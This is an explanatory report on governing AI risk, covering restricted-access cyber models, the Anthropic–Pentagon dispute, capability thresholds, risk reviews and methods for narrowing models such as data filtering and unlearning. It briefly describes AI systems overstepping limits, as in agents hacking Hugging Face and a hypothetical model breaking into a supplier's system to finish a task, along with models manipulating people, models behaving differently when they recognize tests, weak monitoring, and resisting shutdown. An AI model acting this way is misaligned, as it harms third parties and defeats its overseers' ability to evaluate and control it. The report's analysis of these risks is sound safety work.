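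On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) on its own. The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Participants may use the model to look for flaws, test compiled programs from the outside, secure devices, and carry out penetration tests (authorized trial attacks). TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that Anthropic didn't plan to make it generally available.

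A *system card* is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the card for Mythos Preview, automated classifiers monitor the partners for misuse but don't block their exchanges. Restricted access takes the place of a technical barrier that would get in the way of defensive work. The summary describes the model's abilities as "valuable for defense but dangerous if broadly available", and access as "restricted to cybersecurity use cases only". It ties the danger to how many people have the model but doesn't score it. Drone operators can look up how many points a Sunday-morning flight earns, but there is no such table for vetting a partner such as a bank.

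Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) doesn't give that credit either. It rates the risk from misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't separately rate the risk of cyberattacks by customers.

OpenAI uses a broader version of vetting. In April 2026 it gave users who pass checks access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with identity checks and monitoring. TechRound quotes OpenAI as reasoning that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

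Verification is less useful if the developer can't see what users do afterwards. OpenAI may add restrictions for customers whose use it can't see, such as those with "zero data retention", whose data it doesn't keep, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Such restrictions are sensible because an identity check at sign-up doesn't show what a user will ask for later.

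Whether vetting lowers risk depends on how many people pass it. In this invented example, the filters on the public model stop 95% of hostile users, while vetted users face no filters:

| Release | People with access | Hostile share | Hostile users stopped | Hostile users left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with filters | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5 |
| Vetted, strict checks | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | None | 0.1 |
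| Vetted, looser checks | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | None | 5 |

The strict program has a fiftieth as many hostile users as the public release. The looser program has as many as the public release, even though its checks halve the hostile share, because it removes the filters for 100,000 people. The looser program may still be worth running, since far more defenders can use it, including volunteers who maintain widely used software and don't work for a large company. A developer can only guess what share of its users are hostile, even though it can count how many it has approved. The example treats all hostile users as equally dangerous, although a skilled one at a security company could do more damage than most.

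Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report, says that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". During those 11 months, however, its risk assessment had relied on protection that was partly missing.

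### The Pentagon dispute

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was already an approved customer and wanted the remaining limits removed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's version of the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those bans in place, after 18 months of vetting.

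In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would either label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation that shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

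Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here."

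Anthropic defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare as an engineer might defend an operational design domain, saying that Claude could not yet do this work reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. It defended the surveillance ban partly on technical grounds too, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. A better model wouldn't resolve that concern, because it is about what the law should forbid.

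Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, and that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for an exception to a ban. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection to phone calls is reasonable, because a commander can't plan around whether a vendor will answer. But the department could have avoided the problem by buying from another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

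Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws:

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
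| Ruling | August 27: Anthropic won on most claims | September 25: Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. Lin also found that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. When Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress hadn't aimed the law at a contractor's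 "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, while the other designation does not. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. A final victory might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, Lin's ruling doesn't require the department to use Claude, and the department had completed about two-thirds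 of its move to other systems by June.

### How much a limit by agreement is worth

Lin's order describes the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts or directly observe how it used the model, so it couldn't measure the share of use outside the limits. Anthropic could have told an assessor that the contract banned using Claude in autonomous weapons, but it couldn't have confirmed that nobody had done so.

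Anthropic could still ask questions, but doing so counted against it. An executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Michael's memo treated the question as evidence that Anthropic might interfere, even though Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that expects such a reaction will probably ask less often and then know even less about whether the customer is keeping to the agreement.

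The agreement still had some force. The department campaigned to remove the bans, which suggests that it expected to obey them, or at least that breaking them would have had consequences. But the department, like the teddy bear maker, could escape the bans by changing supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, with safeguards that Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Anthropic's departure makes Claude less likely to operate an autonomous weapon, but it may not have much changed the chance that some model will.

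A technical block would have given an assessor better evidence that the department couldn't exceed the limits. But the department, as a military customer, wanted proof that its supplier couldn't interfere, and a block would have given it more reason to worry. Anthropic's arrangement gave the department most of that assurance but didn't provide the evidence an assessor would need.

### Judging a model by its dangerous capabilities

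The rival approach assesses a general model by what it can do and mostly ignores what customers say they will do with it. The developer picks a few skills that could contribute to a catastrophe, tests whether the model has them, and sets *capability thresholds* at which the developer must add safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Findings about capability can also lead to a use restriction, as when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do.

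This approach doesn't need a list of uses, unlike scoring hazards use by use. A developer can test for weapons knowledge before it has any customers, and the result doesn't depend on whether customers later keep their promises. The result also applies to people who never signed a contract, including people who steal the model and the developer's own staff. These are strong advantages for rare, extreme harms, because a single out-of-domain use might cause a catastrophe.

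Capability tests also cover only chosen tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one with those tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. Success on a task proves that a model has a skill, but if the model solves nearly all the tasks, testers know only that its limit lies somewhere beyond them.

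Anthropic has the same difficulty. Its best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", according to ai.rud.is, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* kept the rating for that threat at "low", though with less confidence. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the results would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

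Even with good tests, people have to decide where a threshold lies and whether a model has reached it. Anthropic updated both its research and weapons thresholds between its two risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So a model can cross a threshold while the risk is still low, which is acceptable for an early warning as long as the developer then acts on it.

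When developers choose which dangerous skills to set thresholds for, they also define a kind of domain. Capability thresholds suit a short list of extreme dangers, but ordinary harms still require an assessment of how the model is used. A chatbot could tell a driver that soft brakes are safe, or rank job applicants unfairly, without coming near a threshold for weapons or automated research.

### Catastrophic risks that a use restriction leaves in place

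Contracts and account checks apply to customers, so they do little to prevent several of the worst dangers, which don't involve a customer breaking the rules.

One danger is theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A thief with a working copy would have signed no usage policy and passed no identity check, and the developer's monitoring wouldn't see what the copy was doing. Anthropic can't shut down even a copy that it has lawfully supplied to the Pentagon. The useful measures against theft are securing the computers that hold the weights and deciding which models to train at all. Restricting a model to 50 trusted partners shouldn't count as protection against theft from the developer itself.

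A second danger is use inside the company. In mid-July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model, which it called "Model 2", was available only internally, so customer restrictions did not apply to it. Staff at a frontier developer also use its models for some of the most consequential work there is, such as writing the code for the next model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their participation.

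Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers the risk from *misaligned* models, which pursue aims that their developer didn't intend. It calls catastrophic harm from customers' use of these models "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". This claim covers misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in some contexts. For internal use, the report describes safeguards that include monitoring, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. These resemble the limits that a company might put on a customer-service agent, but here Anthropic both sets the limits and benefits from getting the work done faster.

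A third danger is misaligned behavior during permitted work. Suppose an approved bank asks a model to look for flaws in the bank's own software, and the model breaks into a supplier's system because that helps it finish the task. The bank has passed every check and asked only for approved work. A classifier monitoring the exchange might notice, but under an arrangement like Glasswing's it wouldn't block the action. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cites two real incidents from 2026: hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models manipulated people on the internet. Benton considers the Hugging Face attack more severe and thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as bad partly through luck.

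Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They also thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

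The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed its publication, although METR says the company redacted nothing and no conclusions changed. A deeper investigation might have found better or worse safeguards.

The risk was rated low because the models had limited capabilities, not because they were well contained. A developer could hope to carry good containment over to its next model, but it can't rely on limited capability in the same way, because developers are working to remove those limits. Jurkovic and colleagues were assessing models from July. A month earlier, 38 hard tasks had not been enough to establish the upper limit of one of those models' capabilities.

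## Making the system itself narrower

Developers can also keep a model's risk low by limiting its abilities. Unlike instructions, filters and vetted access, such a limit still works if someone steals the model's weights, because a model that never learned virology, for example, still won't know it.

### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes that governments regulate AI systems by what they can do. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled development of advanced AI, rates each system as strong or weak in three properties:

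| Property | A strong system can | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight | Driverless cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, driverless cars |
| Intelligence | Match human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

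AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero taught itself several board and video games, and o3 is an OpenAI model built for reasoning. The number of strong properties determines the risk tier, from RT0 to RT3. The top tier, RT4, depends on computing power:

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | National authorities audit the system, including by red-teaming |
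| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system is controllable, secure and robust to misuse, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned in the same way |

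Each strong property adds a tier, so a system in RT1 to RT3 that loses its generality drops one tier. A future car that drove better than any human would be strong in autonomy and intelligence, which would put it in RT2. If it could also write software and run a company at an expert level, it would be in RT3. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor expert, so it belongs in RT1.

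The step from RT3 down to RT2 matters most in practice. For RT2, the institute wants a numerical limit on risk, like the one it describes for US nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the annual chance of a meltdown is below one in a million. For RT3, it wants a mathematical proof, including proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model. Many of today's AI agents are probably strong in all three properties, so the rule would effectively ban them, while a narrow product of equal skill could still be sold.

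Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives a softer version of the tiers, in which an RT3 system needs a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk stays within authorized limits. Aguirre would also make developers of RT3 systems strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. Developers of narrow systems could escape strict liability only if the system has a fixed, limited scope of tasks that it was "specifically designed and trained for". The garage's booking chatbot wouldn't qualify, because an instruction to discuss only bookings changes neither the model's design nor its training. This test is much stricter than paragraph 12 of the EU's draft guidelines, under which consistent wording can be enough. Aguirre also wants assessors to assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model.

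Counting properties gives some odd results. By the institute's examples, MuZero, which plays games, is strong in both generality and intelligence, so it is in RT2, while GPT-4 is in RT1. A mediocre program that ranks job applicants is weak in all three properties, so it would be in RT0, with no requirements, although the EU AI Act would class it as high-risk. The institute designed the tiers mainly around loss of control and large-scale harm, so they are a poor guide to the everyday harm that simple software can do.

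Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also use three properties, but different ones: intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence. A developer can train an agent on limited data for one task, or derive it from a general model, and then restrict its actions to the same field, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot.

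They think such agents might be safe to operate if their limited abilities make the remaining risk small enough, but they warn that narrow AIs could collude. Collusion is also a problem for the tiers, because several narrow agents could together have the breadth that each one lacks, and an authority that rates them one at a time would miss that combined breadth.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to remove that subject from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The full filter works in three steps:

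1. A language model draws up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics.
2. A program searches every training document for those keywords. About 92% of documents contain too few to raise concern and stay in.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it judges unwanted.

The strictest version skips the third step and drops every document that the keywords flag, which was 8.42% of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, even with the classifier.

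O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

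The removal also held through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards. The Wikipedia result matters for companies that adapt a model to their own documents, because they could weaken added safeguards without meaning to.

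But when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, describes the same limit for models connected to online search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if a person could run the same search, though this is probably less true of a capable model that can combine and explain what it finds. In their tests, a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, stopped models from using supplied passages in this way, but none of their defences withstood the hardest combined test. In a later comment on open-weight models in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien calls filtering alone insufficient and doesn't expect it to hold up as models become more capable.

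Removing whole documents also discards useful text, because a long, otherwise harmless article may contain one unwanted paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the input but didn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

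When the researchers replaced medical content in the training data with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the最equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their scores in biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not drop noticeably. A more sensitive test of text prediction showed that they became somewhat worse at biology, but less so than when the researchers removed whole documents to get the same effect on medicine.

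The largest token-filtered models still answered health questions, and a separate AI model rated those answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. For someone with chest pain, a confused answer could be worse than a refusal. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so a developer can fix this problem but must add refusal training to do so.

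Results from AI companies are smaller or less public. In one experiment, Anthropic filtered documents it scored as harmful out of the training data for what it calls a medium-sized model. The model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's score above chance. Scores on standard benchmarks did not drop significantly. A stricter threshold would remove more harmful knowledge, but also more useful knowledge.

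Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. An outside assessor can't give a filter much credit without knowing what it removed and how the developer tested the result.

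Filtering training data has some drawbacks that don't appear in benchmark scores. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues note that filters make errors, internet text comes in many languages, and whether a document is harmful depends on context. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that a filter removes. Filtering out one subject also leaves the model almost as general as before. A chatbot with no virology can still write code, rank job applicants and reassure a driver whose brakes feel soft, so it would normally stay in the same risk tier.

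### Removing knowledge after training

*Unlearning* adjusts a finished model to suppress its knowledge of a subject while preserving everything else. It costs much less than training a new model, but the results have been fragile. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers could consistently undo existing techniques with at most several hundred steps of further training. Rathi and Radford found filtering training data ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

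The removal can also fail by accident. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model, a routine way to make it cheaper to run. A safety certificate for the original model would therefore provide little evidence about the safety of the compressed version that customers use. The paper proposes a more durable method but tests it only on multiple-choice questions.

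A newer approach confines the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) divides the model's parameters into a group to keep and a group to remove:

1. When the model trains on the unwanted subject, only the parameters in the removable group change.
2. When it trains on anything else, the removable group is set to zero, so the model learns to work without it.
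3. After training, the developer sets the removable group to zero permanently.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to an existing *mixture-of-experts* model, which consists of many sub-networks called experts. A router gives each expert i a score r_i(x) for an input x and uses only the experts with the highest scores. The method reserves a set H of experts for hazardous knowledge. During training on general text, it changes the scores as follows:

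new score = r_i(x) if expert i is outside H, and −∞ if expert i is in H

The router can then never send general text to a reserved expert, so the original experts have to handle that text alone. The hazardous knowledge they already held should fade because training no longer reinforces it.

Anthropic has tested a related method called GRAM, which gives a model a removable compartment for each category of dual-use knowledge. One training run could produce a version with virology knowledge for approved laboratories and a version without it for the public. Training a separate filtered frontier model for each group would be too expensive. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model, and isn't sure it ever will.

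O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for models that stay on the developer's computers, in which the developer filters the model and gives only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. Filtered models can still use a passage supplied to them, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would be useful here.

### Building a specialist

Filtering and unlearning remove one subject from a general model. Developers can instead build a specialist model, which covers a single subject and leaves out nearly everything else. There are three main ways to do this: train a model from scratch on data from one field, *distil* one by training a small model to imitate a larger one, or *prune* a general model by deleting the parts not needed for the job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested all three and found difficulties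 with each.

They first tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. Each input contained 64 bits and a code that selected a task. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a different group of four bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. In the combined task, it had to determine this for all 16 of those bits together.

None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. Of the 40 networks trained on the simple tasks as well, 27 learned it, typically within 200 million examples.

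The simple tasks probably helped because the combined answer can be worked out from their answers. If the four groups are odd, even, odd and odd, three are odd, so the total is odd. A network that already has the four small answers needs to combine only four values instead of 16. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that many real skills don't depend on each other this strongly. Driverless cars, for instance, don't need training on a broad collection of text.

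In a more realistic experiment, the researchers tried to make small models that predict Python code well. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and then trained it further on Python. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new model or distilling one from a larger Llama. However, after further training, deleting randomly chosen parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python, so the model apparently had no separate Python section that the researchers could keep on its own.

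The researchers also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so although the models were smaller, nobody showed that they were narrower. In the experiment with bits, pruning a network for one skill often left another skill partly recoverable. Extra training that pushed unneeded connections towards zero solved this in that small network, but the researchers didn't check whether it also works in language models. Before lowering a pruned model's score, an assessor should therefore ask for tests of the skills it is supposed to have lost.

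*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) combines two of these methods by suppressing a skill in a general model, then training a new model to imitate the suppressed one. The new model starts with random parameters, so it has no hidden remains of the old skill. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. The evidence comes from models of up to 500 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones.

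The proposed tiers could discourage distillation. Aguirre counts the computing power used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total, much as the EU does, presumably to stop developers from using distillation to evade the cap. A specialist distilled from a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore be placed in RT4 however narrow it was, even though Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest distillation as one way to make safer agents.

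### Whether general models beat specialists

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on about half financial and half general text. GPT-4, a general model released the same month, did better on most of the financial tasks researchers later used to compare them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because GPT-4 was probably much larger and about half of BloombergGPT's training data was general. But the result was discouraging for companies that planned to build specialized models, since a rented general model could outperform one they had paid to train.

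Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best models for mathematics and code could also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. In late 2026, general models still lead in both. Most models sold for a single field are general models with extra training, so they may be better in that field without being narrower.

One explanation is that training on varied text makes a model better at specific tasks. A model that answers questions about tax has to understand carelessly worded messages, do arithmetic and follow the structure of a legal rule, and it may learn each of these skills better from text that has nothing to do with tax. The experiment with bits is a small, clean example of this. If the effect is common, a developer that trains only on tax documents will get a worse tax adviser than one that trains on a wider range of text.

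Some tasks can be done very well by specialized systems. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any human, though it can't hold a conversation. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Both systems have a well-defined job, plenty of data about it and a clear measure of success. Office work rarely has all three, and a customer's next question can be about almost anything. The Future of Life Institute claims that tools built for specific problems could deliver almost all the benefits that people expect from more general AI. That is plausible for protein folding and driving, but much less so for the mixed requests that people bring to ChatGPT.

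Michaud and colleagues think that whether a general model can be made narrower depends on what it has learned. If its ability comes from many separate skills, engineers should be able to transfer the few that a job needs into a smaller model. But if it comes from a single general method of reasoning, an equally strong narrow system may be hard to build.

The filtering experiments partly support the first view, since filtering could remove medical knowledge while other scores held steady. But those models kept nearly all of their general training. Leaving one subject out of a broad model seems to have little effect on its other abilities, at least at the sizes tested. Nobody has shown that developers can leave out almost all general training and keep the same level of skill in language-based work.

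### Harm within a narrow field

Even a system that does only one thing can do great harm. Aguirre gives the example of an expert virology AI that is narrow and takes no actions of its own. It would be strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT1, the same tier as a robotic lawn mower. Its developer could train it without telling anyone. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system "should probably go in a higher tier".

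Narrowness makes a system easier to assess, but it doesn't limit how severe a failure can be. A trading bot can lose a great deal of money in seconds without any general knowledge, and the driverless cars that entered closed work zones were built only to drive.

Narrowing the virology system could even make it more dangerous if the developer left out the general model's training to refuse harmful requests. A regulator could correct for this by adding a list of sensitive fields to the count of properties, much as Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses. Aguirre notes that a former US executive order on AI had a similar structure for biological capabilities.
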